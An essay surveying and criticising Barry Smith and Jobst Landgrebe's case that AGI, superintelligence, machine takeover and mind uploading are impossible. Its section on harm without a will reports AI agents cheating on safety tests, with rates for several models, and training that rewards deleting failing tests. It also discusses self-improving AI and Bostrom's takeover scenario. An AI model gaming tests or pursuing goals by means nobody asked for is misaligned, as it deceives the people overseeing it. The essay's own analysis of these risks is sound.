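# Barry Smith's rejection of AI existential risk and the singularity

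## Who Barry Smith is and why he thinks general machine intelligence is impossible

Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. He argues that no machine will ever equal human intelligence, and that the fear of machines taking over the world is therefore misplaced. He developed the argument with Jobst Landgrebe, a German scientist and entrepreneur, who co-wrote nearly all the texts on it. They argue that such machines are mathematically impossible, a stronger claim than that of the many critics who doubt they will arrive soon.

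Smith works on ontology, both as the philosophical study of what kinds of things there are and as the branch of information science that builds formal catalogues of those kinds, so that databases from different laboratories can work together. He is the lead developer of Basic Formal Ontology, a catalogue of the most general categories. More than 450 ontology groups use it, according to the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, and it is now part of an international standard. Landgrebe has a medical degree and a doctorate in biochemistry, as Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, notes in a review of their book. He also has a background in mathematics and founded Cognotekt, a company whose AI systems have handled insurance claims and medical bills since 2013. Both men praise narrow AI, meaning systems for particular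 tasks such as translation or image recognition.

Routledge published Landgrebe and Smith's main book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in 2022 and a revised and expanded edition with the same core argument in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defended the argument again that October in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

The book is a response to several claims about where AI is heading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human across nearly all tasks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the singularity, a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that the process becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, and the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea in academic work. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) opens with Elon Musk's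 2020 remark that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, on its way to becoming "an immortal dictator". Such outcomes are called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

Smith and Landgrebe argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which these claims all depend on, is impossible. They define AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world at least about as well as people do. They reason that without AGI, superintelligence and the singularity are impossible too. They also argue that machines can have no will of their own, but they rely mainly on the mathematical argument.

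### The argument in steps

The book's foreword sets the argument out, and Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a long review by an anonymous reader, condenses it. In outline it runs:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the human brain and body.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. Computers can run only mathematical models.
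4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

On this view, more data or faster chips would not help, because the obstacle lies in what the book calls "a priori reasons of mathematics". The authors put AGI in the same class as the perpetual-motion machine. The third step applies to neural networks as well as hand-written programs, because training a network is a way of finding a model automatically, and the resulting model is a very long equation.

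Everything depends on what "complex" means. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, goes through the seven properties that the book lists:

- Complex systems evolve. Elements come and go, and new kinds of element or interaction can appear.
- Their elements play different roles, as different molecules do in a cell, and an element can change its role.
- All four fundamental forces of physics act in them together, which the book calls force overlay.
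- They are non-ergodic, so that averages over their possible states do not predict the path they take.
- They are driven: an outside source of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
- They depend on context, and the border between system and surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Organisms have all seven. So, the authors think, does the human mind.

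They contrast complex systems with the solar system. Considered only as a set of bodies that attract one another, the solar system has fixed elements and variables, and so a fixed phase space, the space of all the states it can occupy. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, remark that moving it a few light weeks towards Alpha Centauri would not change its behaviour. They call it a logic system, meaning that explicit equations can capture its behaviour. They also count cars and all neural networks as logic systems, so on their account GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is complicated but not complex.

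The border is less clear than the terms suggest. Even the motion of three bodies under gravity can be chaotic and has no general solution that can be written as a formula. Simon points out that NASA nonetheless used good enough approximations to bring samples home from one asteroid and knock another off its course. The book's own definition of an "adequate" model allows deviations from reality that do not matter for the purpose at hand. So the second step of the argument requires models of complex systems to be too inexact for intelligence, not just inexact.

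Smith and Landgrebe give a shorter argument in the book, that whatever runs on a computer is a process of a logic system and can therefore model only a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses the model with the thing it models, and gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules and produce patterns one can discover only by running it. Smith and Landgrebe answered in 2024 that such programs mimic some of a complex system's output without being complex systems. That may be true, but a machine that mimicked enough of the output of human intelligence would satisfy the second half of their definition of AGI, which requires only that it cope.

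The 2021 paper rejects the idea that intelligence could evolve inside a computer without anyone designing it. Chalmers had argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. The paper answers that evolution had no plan and worked through an immense series of chance events, that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive, and that emulating evolution would be harder than emulating one of its products. These objections make a deliberate copy of natural evolution look hopeless, but they have less force against training methods that borrow only the general idea of trial and selection.

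### The earlier version, about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, based the same argument on human dialogue. They argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation, so no program can reproduce it. Since AGI would need this ability, they concluded that AGI is impossible. They gave three reasons why conversation can't be modeled. Dialogues do not meet the conditions for any known type of model. Dialogues also vary too much for any collection of training data to be large enough. And much of what people mean never appears in their words. For instance, a pause can mean that the conversation is over, that the other person may speak, or that a battle of wills has begun, and a listener uses a lifetime of experience to tell which.

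This version included forecasts that can be checked, including the authors' claim that most people would rapidly sense that they were talking to a machine. In the experiment reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators had to tell a human from a machine in text conversations. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the actual person more than 70% of the time, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). Without the persona, it did not pass reliably. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish, where the experimenters had expected a machine to find imitation harder. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

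The forecast of quick detection was wrong, at least for short chats. The larger claim is harder to settle, because the 2019 paper had already rejected Turing's test as a criterion and referred to mastering dialogue "in its full generality". The English-language tests were text chats between strangers that lasted only minutes, and judges who knew language models well did better. The paper also ruled out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by maximising a score, on the ground that nothing in a conversation could supply the score. Developers have since found a usable score by training a second model on people's preferences between answers and using its ratings.

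### Ergodicity and the gamble

The 2026 paper's formal argument centers on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one path equals the average over all possible paths. The paper uses the measure-theoretic definition, in which every region of the state space that a path never leaves has probability 0 or 1.

The paper illustrates the failure of ergodicity with a gamble taken from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But over many rounds a player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, a loss of roughly 5%.

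Suppose four players each start with $100 and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four equally likely sequences of wins and losses. They end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the expected fortune is above $13,000 while the typical player has about 50 cents, because a few enormous winnings pull the average up.

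From here the paper moves to machine learning. A learning program looks for a function f that makes small errors on n training examples. It minimises the empirical risk,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. What its makers care about is the true risk, the expected error on cases the system will meet in use. A low empirical risk is good evidence of a low true risk if both sets of cases come from the same distribution. Human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith argue, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training, and excellent training results guarantee nothing.

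This problem is real, and engineers call it distributional shift, but the gamble is non-ergodic and has no such shift. A coin and two numbers describe it completely, so anyone can calculate the spread of fortunes after any number of rounds. A program trained on a few thousand rounds would recover the rule, and the rule would stay correct because the coin never changes. The authors warn that success with the gamble does not show that one can model non-ergodic phenomena in general, since the example "does not generalise to real complex systems". That is fair, but it also means the example cannot support their conclusion about those systems.

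Other cases also show that ergodicity and predictability are separate properties. A series of fair coin tosses is ergodic, but nobody can predict the next toss. A single planet on a Newtonian orbit is not ergodic by the paper's definition, because it keeps to one ellipse and never visits the others that its energy would allow, yet astronomers can predict its position centuries ahead. The argument requires the claim that human life keeps producing situations unlike anything in the training data, in ways that no model can accommodate. That claim may be right, but it does not follow from the theorem about averages.

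When the data distribution shifts, the standard theory no longer guarantees that a model will succeed, but it does not predict that the model will fail. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's partial emulation of a mind to a forecast's partial emulation of the weather. Forecasts are useful for several days ahead even though they have no guarantee of success. One has to measure how far a trained model generalizes beyond its training data, and Landgrebe and Smith have separate objections to the benchmark scores used to measure this.

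Defenders of neural networks can cite a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as one likes. The 2026 paper answers this well. The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it, and it assumes a fixed function, which is what is in dispute. The paper accepts that the capacity to represent is not the bottleneck, so neither side has a proof.

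### Rapaport: what kind of impossibility?

William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, asks in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* what "cannot" means in the book's claim that mathematics cannot model complex systems. It could mean that nobody currently knows a method (the epistemic reading) or that there can be no method (the logical reading). The book asserts the logical reading and uses the halting problem as a model, where Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But the book contains no comparable proof. It surveys the known methods, finds each inadequate, and cites the opinions of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg that no revolution in mathematics will come.

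The wording of the argument often fits the weaker reading. The 2021 paper says that no one can engineer an intelligent agent "using the mathematics which exists today". Smith told the University at Buffalo that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." The 2026 paper provides the clearest evidence. It says outright that a complex system's dynamics need not be uncomputable once someone knows them, but that nobody can obtain the models. This is a claim about what people will manage to find out. It could be true, but it is not a proven mathematical limit like the undecidability of the halting problem.

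Rapaport also objects to the book's claim that the only way to build AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. He thinks a partial model might do. Human drivers are not perfect either, and a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than they do. He compares insisting on full emulation to saying that the only way to the moon is a ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when there are rockets.

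Smith and Landgrebe replied in 2024 that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that masters a new situation while foraging, without trial and error. They attributed this limit to the foundations of human mathematical ability, which they said are almost certainly biological and let people describe only regularities.

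The first part of this is fair to the book, given its definition of an adequate model. But if a model only has to be good enough for its purpose, someone has to show for each purpose that no model is good enough. A general thesis about complex systems can't show that. The second part is a conjecture about human mathematicians, and it fits poorly with neural networks, whose equations no mathematician works out by hand. The 2026 paper extends the conjecture to optimisation algorithms, but without a proof. The authors say only that they "do not think" these algorithms can find adequate models.

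### Simon: how well do people cope?

If people live among complex systems that no one can model, how do they manage? Simon finds in the authors' earlier work what he calls the coping argument:

1. Some complex systems admit no adequate computer model.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If human brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of these systems adequately.
4. So human brains are not computers.

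The 2021 paper contains the elements of this argument. According to the paper, an artificial agent would have to cope with surroundings produced by complex systems, as when a self-driving car meets a low flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. On this view, no one can build such an agent because these interactions can't be modeled.

Simon replies that "cope" could mean two things, and that either meaning undermines the argument. If it means doing as well as one would with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then people do not cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con-men. If it means getting by with rules of thumb that mostly work, then people do cope, but the third premise loses its support, because rules of thumb are easy to compute and a machine could get by with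 them too.

Smith and Landgrebe disowned the argument in 2024, saying that their book contains nothing like it. They agreed that it is flawed and left Simon to repair it. They also called its first premise false, which must be a slip, since that premise is the central claim of their book. One of their reasons for rejecting the argument was that humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche, because they can apply their intelligence to any subject at any place and time.

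It is not clear that they can do without it. In the same reply they wrote that humans "have evolved, in brief, to cope" with an environment full of changing complex systems, and the 2026 paper defines intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If this is the ability machines must lack, Simon's question about how adequate the responses are and what produces them applies again. Smith and Landgrebe say that nobody knows how even a parrot does it. But if nobody knows how brains do it, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a computer never will.

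## Why Smith rejects superintelligence, the singularity and machine takeover

A machine takeover would need a machine capable of overpowering humanity and, as usually described, one that wanted to. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine can be superintelligent, because none can have even ordinary human intelligence, and that no machine can have a will. They treat either point as enough to rule out takeover.

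### Superintelligence and the singularity

The singularity depends on a loop in which people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI, that AI designs a better one, and each round goes faster than the last. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this loop can never lead to general intelligence. An AI that rewrites its own code is still an algorithm running on a computer, and so is anything it writes. If no algorithm can reproduce the behaviour of a complex system, none of the AI's successors can either, however many rounds there are.

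This argument works if the limit is a limit of mathematics itself. But their 2024 appeal to biology suggests that it is a limit of human mathematicians, in which case it might not apply to a machine, and they have not proved that it would.

The loop also requires only an AI that is good at AI research, not the general intelligence that Landgrebe and Smith assume it needs. A program might speed up work on its successors and still be unable to look after children in a playground, one of the tasks they say no machine will manage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the book draws on *The Singularity May Never Be Near* by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who argues among other things that each round of improvement might bring smaller gains. That is a reason to doubt runaway progress even if AGI is possible.

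In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith apply their case to Harris, an author trained in neuroscience who thinks that superintelligence is inevitable and has warned that it might treat people "like ants". They complain that he never asks what intelligence is. Following Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the 1920s, they define it as an organism's capacity to adapt to new situations. It appears suddenly, in actions that serve the organism's goals and that it has not learned through training or trial and error. Crows and rabbits have it, within the limits of their instincts. Humans can also think about any subject, so they can plan things like submarines that let them survive where they otherwise could not.

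The chapter adds that nobody knows how brains do this. Brain imaging cannot show what individual atoms and ions are doing. Even complete data would not reveal general laws, because the events in one person's brain differ from those in another's. The chapter concludes that no computer will have the intelligence of a rabbit, and that a machine that looks down on people as people look down on ants is a fantasy.

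Scheler's definition concerns how behaviour comes about as well as how successful it is. A program that learned by trial and error fails the definition no matter how well it performs. Landgrebe and Smith accept this consequence, writing in 2024 that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is more capable at Go than humans but not more intelligent. But Harris is worried about capability. A program that could outplan every government would be just as dangerous if it used methods that Scheler would not have called intelligent.

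### The dispute over benchmarks

People usually cite scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, as evidence that machines are becoming more capable. In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith explain why they distrust these scores. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model tries to fix each problem, and the project's own automatic tests check whether it has succeeded. The highest reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for quality, were near 80%.

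In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting that score. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that the solutions had been in their training data.

These faults affect the score in opposite directions. Contamination of the training data makes models look better than they are, because they can reproduce answers they have already seen. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse. OpenAI audited only problems that the model kept failing, so the 59.4% suggests that many of the model's apparent failures were the benchmark's fault, but it is not an estimate of how much of the whole benchmark is broken. The contamination supports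 Landgrebe and Smith's claim that SWE-bench Verified overstated what models can do, but the tests that rejected correct solutions do not.

They also point to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, when comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The authors fairly note that some of the gap reflects longer and harder tasks. In another study, researchers hid wrong answer options from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the hidden options, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The paper treats all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops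 being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Landgrebe and Smith say that a compromised test cannot establish an ability but doesn't show that the ability is missing, and they do not claim that bad benchmarks prove their thesis. They also grant that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly.

They do predict that if evaluators used material that was held out of training and constantly renewed, machines would prove unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). They presumably mean new kinds of problem, because the prediction is already false if taken literally. Models routinely handle sentences that nobody has written before. But the same paper confidently states that any test of this sort of reliability would itself become a target. If so, nobody could ever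 properly check the prediction.

### Riemann and the hospital

Open problems in mathematics come close to the test they ask for, because there is no known solution to leak. Six weeks after the date on their paper, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with its model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

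The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the Riemann hypothesis, not just a similar-looking statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had then accepted the proof.

Landgrebe and Smith's framework allows a reply. Smith told the University at Buffalo in 2022 that machine learning can beat humans in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but that this does not mean it can discover the rules of any activity in an open environment. A Lean proof is such a confined setting, because the definitions and rules are fixed and a checker either accepts or rejects each step. Mathematics would then be a logic system, and proving theorems would be like playing Go. Landgrebe and Smith remarked in 2023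 that nobody says a theorem-proving program understands its formulas. Williams, too, thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that a model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim that AI will always be narrow much less reassuring than it seemed in 2022. Checking a proof means following rules, while finding one means choosing among endless lines of attack, and the rules do not show which are promising. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians cannot yet tell how many new ideas Alpöge's proof contains, because it is so long and rough. But if work like this counts as narrow, then narrow AI can do some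 of the most admired intellectual work there is.

It also weakens one support for the impossibility argument. Smith doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come because of the record and prospects of human mathematicians. Mathematicians now work with machines, and nobody knows what they will produce together.

Medicine is harder for Landgrebe and Smith to explain away, because a patient is a complex system by their own definition. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic tool in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. Microsoft tried it on simulated versions of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to Park Jeong-min's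 Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (2026). On cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison somewhat favors the machine, since in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle the hardest cases. The journal also publishes its cases, so some may have been in the training data, though this is less of a concern for the emergency cases. Simulated cases also don't test how the machine would handle a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

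Landgrebe and Smith could say that diagnosis relies on regular patterns of disease. In 2024 they agreed that a doctor who recognises seasonal flu is approximating a complex system with a simple one. But in that case a simple approximation can be good enough to beat generalist doctors at part of their job. This is what Rapaport meant when he said that a partial model might be enough.

### AI that works on AI

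If narrow AI can prove theorems and diagnose rare diseases, it may also be able to do AI research, and self-improvement would not have to wait for AGI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that research, the judgement needed to choose good experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, AI models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025.

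Jaffe and Sherburn then put the result into an existing forecasting model, which raised its probability of a singularity driven by better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. They also chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, which Landgrebe and Smith would recognise as confined settings. Real research programmes can take months to show whether an idea was any good. But the AI model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so a comparison at equal cost might have favoured it more.

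Evidence from Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory, is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

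Both accounts could be true. Research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI help might be keeping progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about more recent work. Neither account describes runaway progress. But Landgrebe and Smith cannot cite the steady trend as support, since their argument includes no estimate of how fast or how far AI can improve before it reaches the limit they believe in.

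### Why they say machines have no will

Smith gave what he called the core argument against Bostrom and others who fear a takeover in an interview with Dormehl, *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022). He argued that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil will, and "Without an evil will, there's nothing to be afraid of." Smith added that people can still fear machines as they fear guns, but the evil then lies with the people who build and use them. The Harris chapter lists dangers of this sort: surveillance by companies and states, online platforms that manipulate their users, and social credit systems that reward and punish citizens.

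Landgrebe and Smith hold that every AI application rests on human intentions, even one that produces random outputs, since somebody intended them to be random. They explain the idea behind this claim most clearly in their 2023 reply to Anders Søgaard, a researcher on language and AI who had argued that language models can understand. Søgaard thought that models grasp how words and sentences relate to one another, and that they could also learn what words refer to if they had input from sensors.

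Landgrebe and Smith answer that words have meaning because people mean something by them. A note on a door reading "back at five" is a pattern of marks with no intention of its own. The person who pinned it there intended to tell visitors something, and a visitor who reads it supplies the meaning again. A language model trains on billions of such patterns and learns which marks tend to follow which. Its output is another pattern, which means something only to the people who read it. Søgaard had imagined a machine with a radio and a camera that was motivated to understand the world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this assumes the machine has a will, which is what they deny.

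Their other reason applies the impossibility argument to the will. They say that nobody can model the will mathematically, so nobody can program one, and that a will could not evolve inside a computer any more than intelligence could. Smith was more cautious in the 2022 interview, saying that computers can't have a will as far as the available evidence goes.

The reply to Søgaard is about where meaning comes from. It may be right, but it does not settle what a machine can do. If a program running a company's computers issues a command to delete the customer records, the records are deleted whether or not the program meant anything by the command.

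### Harm without a will

Robert West of University College London made a related point in a symposium on the book. West (2024), in *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, suggests judging intelligence by output, as people do with one another. West notes that developers are already building agents that create their own inputs and work through a task in many steps, and argues that little more is needed for a system to have something like a purpose. By this West means a lasting goal of maximising some quantity by whatever means the system rates best. Such systems might resemble Kali, the Hindu goddess of destruction, or Thor, the Norse protector of humanity, and West thinks much would depend on whether a rich few or the public controlled them.

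Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that nobody can infer intelligence from output, that these programs "just compute what they were parametrised to compute", and that machines which evolve by themselves into something new are science fiction. This does not answer West's main point, because a program can be parametrised to maximise a quantity by whatever means score best. They gave a similar answer to Simon, who had raised the possibility of computers better than people at gaining power. They said that seeking power requires a will and that computers can never have one. But a chess program takes its opponent's queen without any desire to win.

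Goodhart's law, which they use to criticize benchmarks, explains how a program without a will can do things its makers never wanted. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it to get a high score on something they can measure. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, which can include deleting a failing test if that raises the score as much as fixing the program.

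AI agents do cheat, and some cheat often. The security company Gray Swan reports in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that, across 25 scenarios in its own safety tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google probably did not intend its model to cheat in most runs. Cheating on a test is far from taking over the world, and the differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce it. Still, these systems pursued a goal in ways that nobody asked for, and one can explain this without assuming that they want anything.

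Smith could answer that people built these systems and set them their tasks, so the fault is human. That is a reasonable point about blame, but the comparison with guns is still a poor one, because a gun does not look for another way to hit its target when the first is blocked. Landgrebe and Smith conceded in 2024 that machines do not always behave as their makers intend. They also cited the nuclear reactor, which they class as a logic system until it gets out of control and becomes a complex system. People have good reason to fear a meltdown even though a reactor has no will.

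Bostrom's scenarios do not rely on malice either. In one that Williams recalls, people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The AI's goal comes from its users. Alpöge and Claude have now proved the hypothesis without any such disaster, but the AI in Bostrom's story has vastly greater powers than Claude. A limit on what machines can do would rule out such an AI, but their lack of a will would not.

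## Why Smith thinks minds cannot be uploaded

Mind uploading means moving a person's mind into a computer. Transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits with technology, see it as a way to escape death. It would also be a route to AGI, because an uploaded human mind would be a machine with human intelligence. In *Unsterblichkeit 2.0* ("Immortality 2.0"), a short paper in German, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) argue that mind uploading is impossible for the same mathematical reasons that AGI is.

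The paper attacks a proposal by Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur. Rothblatt imagines downloading enough of a brain's neural connections to make a "mindfile" and merging it with software called "mindware". The same person would then exist as software. She argues that a self is only a characteristic way of picturing the world and a pattern of reactions to it, and that software can hold this information as well as a brain can. In her view, digital people could even have children by combining their mindware with a partner's.

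*Seele digital* (Jansen and Klein, 2022), the collection that includes the German paper, mentions an American project, LifeNaut, that already offers to make "mind files". What such a file could achieve depends on its contents. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up. Rothblatt's proposal requires an emulation, which would find the memory or report that it was missing.

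### The five steps

The argument starts from the claims that mind and body form one inseparable continuum and that consciousness comes from a material process in this continuum, which is a complex system. The other three steps are the same as in the argument against AGI: nobody can model such systems, computers can run only mathematical models, and so no computer can replace the mind-body continuum.

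The two claims about the mind are materialist. Landgrebe and Smith adapt the view of the eighteenth-century French materialist La Mettrie that every mental event is a physical event in the brain. They also reject the philosopher Donald Davidson's claim that there are no strict laws of the mental. They think that the laws of nature govern thoughts as strictly as they govern anything else, but that the brain is too complex for anyone to write down how.

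They add that the mind depends on more than the brain. Blood flow and hormones affect the nervous system, so a copy would have to include much of the body. The brain also keeps changing its own parts, since forming a memory creates new molecules and connections. They argue that mathematical functions cannot describe this, because a function links a fixed set of inputs to a fixed set of outputs. But fixed sets can still describe something that grows. The set of all finite lists is fixed, yet it contains lists of every length, and a program with fixed rules can lengthen a list for as long as it runs. The real difficulty is that nobody knows the rules by which a brain grows and changes.

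The claim that mind and body are inseparable suggests another objection. If a mind is certain processes in a living body, then a computer could at best run an emulation of it, according to the paper, and Rothblatt would be wrong to call the result the same person. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether a human being can literally move to a computer through a transfer of information alone. If the procedure left the brain unharmed, the original person would get up and go home, and the software would seem to be somebody else.

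Two other contributors to *Seele digital* disagree about this, as Jansen and Klein explain in their introduction. Georg Gasser thinks that strict identity is hard to preserve in some scenarios, but that psychological continuity is realistic and would probably satisfy the human wish to go on existing. Ludger Jansen thinks that a computer could probably imitate a particular person's behaviour, but doubts that it would be conscious or would be that person. Landgrebe and Smith deny that even the imitation is possible, so they do not have to settle what makes someone the same person over time.

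### Two obstacles

Landgrebe and Smith say that anyone building an upload would need to understand how the body's cells produce consciousness, so that a program could do the same job, and would also need the complete molecular configuration of one person's neurons. They say that nobody has either or ever will.

An engineer who had the general understanding but no data about a particular person might be able to build a mind, but not a copy of anyone's. If the engineer had only the data, it would be an enormous file that the engineer didn't know how to run.

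Supporters of whole brain emulation, reproducing a brain's workings in software, hope to avoid much of the first problem by copying the brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, without first understanding how the whole brain works. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that the wiring is probably not enough. A connectome leaves out hormones and chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, such chemicals affect every neuron and every connection. Drugs can make people sleepy, excited or delusional, probably without changing the wiring at all. If a faithful copy has to include every molecule, Mandelbaum thinks emulation is unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

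Landgrebe and Smith assume that a copy would need this much detail, but they do not show it. People stay themselves through fevers and general anaesthetics, and even as their cells continually replace their molecules. So the exact state of every molecule cannot be essential to being a particular person. A copy could leave out a great deal, but nobody yet knows how much.

### The argument from physics

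The most serious challenge to Landgrebe and Smith is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith set out how their opponents apply this to the brain. The brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how its state changes. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes according to

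U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ).

Here H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the initial state into the state after a time t. A quantum computer can calculate this change to any desired precision, so there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they cannot argue that the mind is non-physical, and they do not try to.

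They reply first that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature, nearly all of which fit artificial or highly idealised settings. This is a good argument against the claim that physics has proved uploading possible, but it does not show that uploading is impossible.

Their second reply is that the calculation needs a Hamiltonian and a starting state, and nobody can obtain these for a brain. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, which the equations would also have to cover. This seems decisive against copying a person particle by particle. Quantum mechanics also forbids perfectly copying an unknown quantum state.

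But engineers do not simulate a car engine particle by particle, and a brain might not require it either. The reply succeeds only if every coarser description would leave out something essential. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, and point out that brain diseases and intoxicating drugs impair thinking even when they disturb only part of that system. This is evidence that the parts matter, but not that every particle does, and a person can lose many brain cells without noticing.

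Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one of the many trajectories a non-ergodic system could take, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment. This is true, but people who want to be uploaded are not asking for predictions. A human life is also a single trajectory, and no human brain can predict its surroundings in general. If the simulated brain reacted to new events as the original would have, it would be as intelligent as the original. The objection therefore fails against uploading, and it fails against AGI for the same reason.

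### One person's mind and minds in general

Simon finds a further argument in the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, and calls it the emulation argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. Some complex systems admit no adequate computer model, and brains are among them.
2. So nobody can emulate a brain accurately enough for whole brain emulation.
3. If nobody can do that, brains are not computers.
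4. So brains are not computers.

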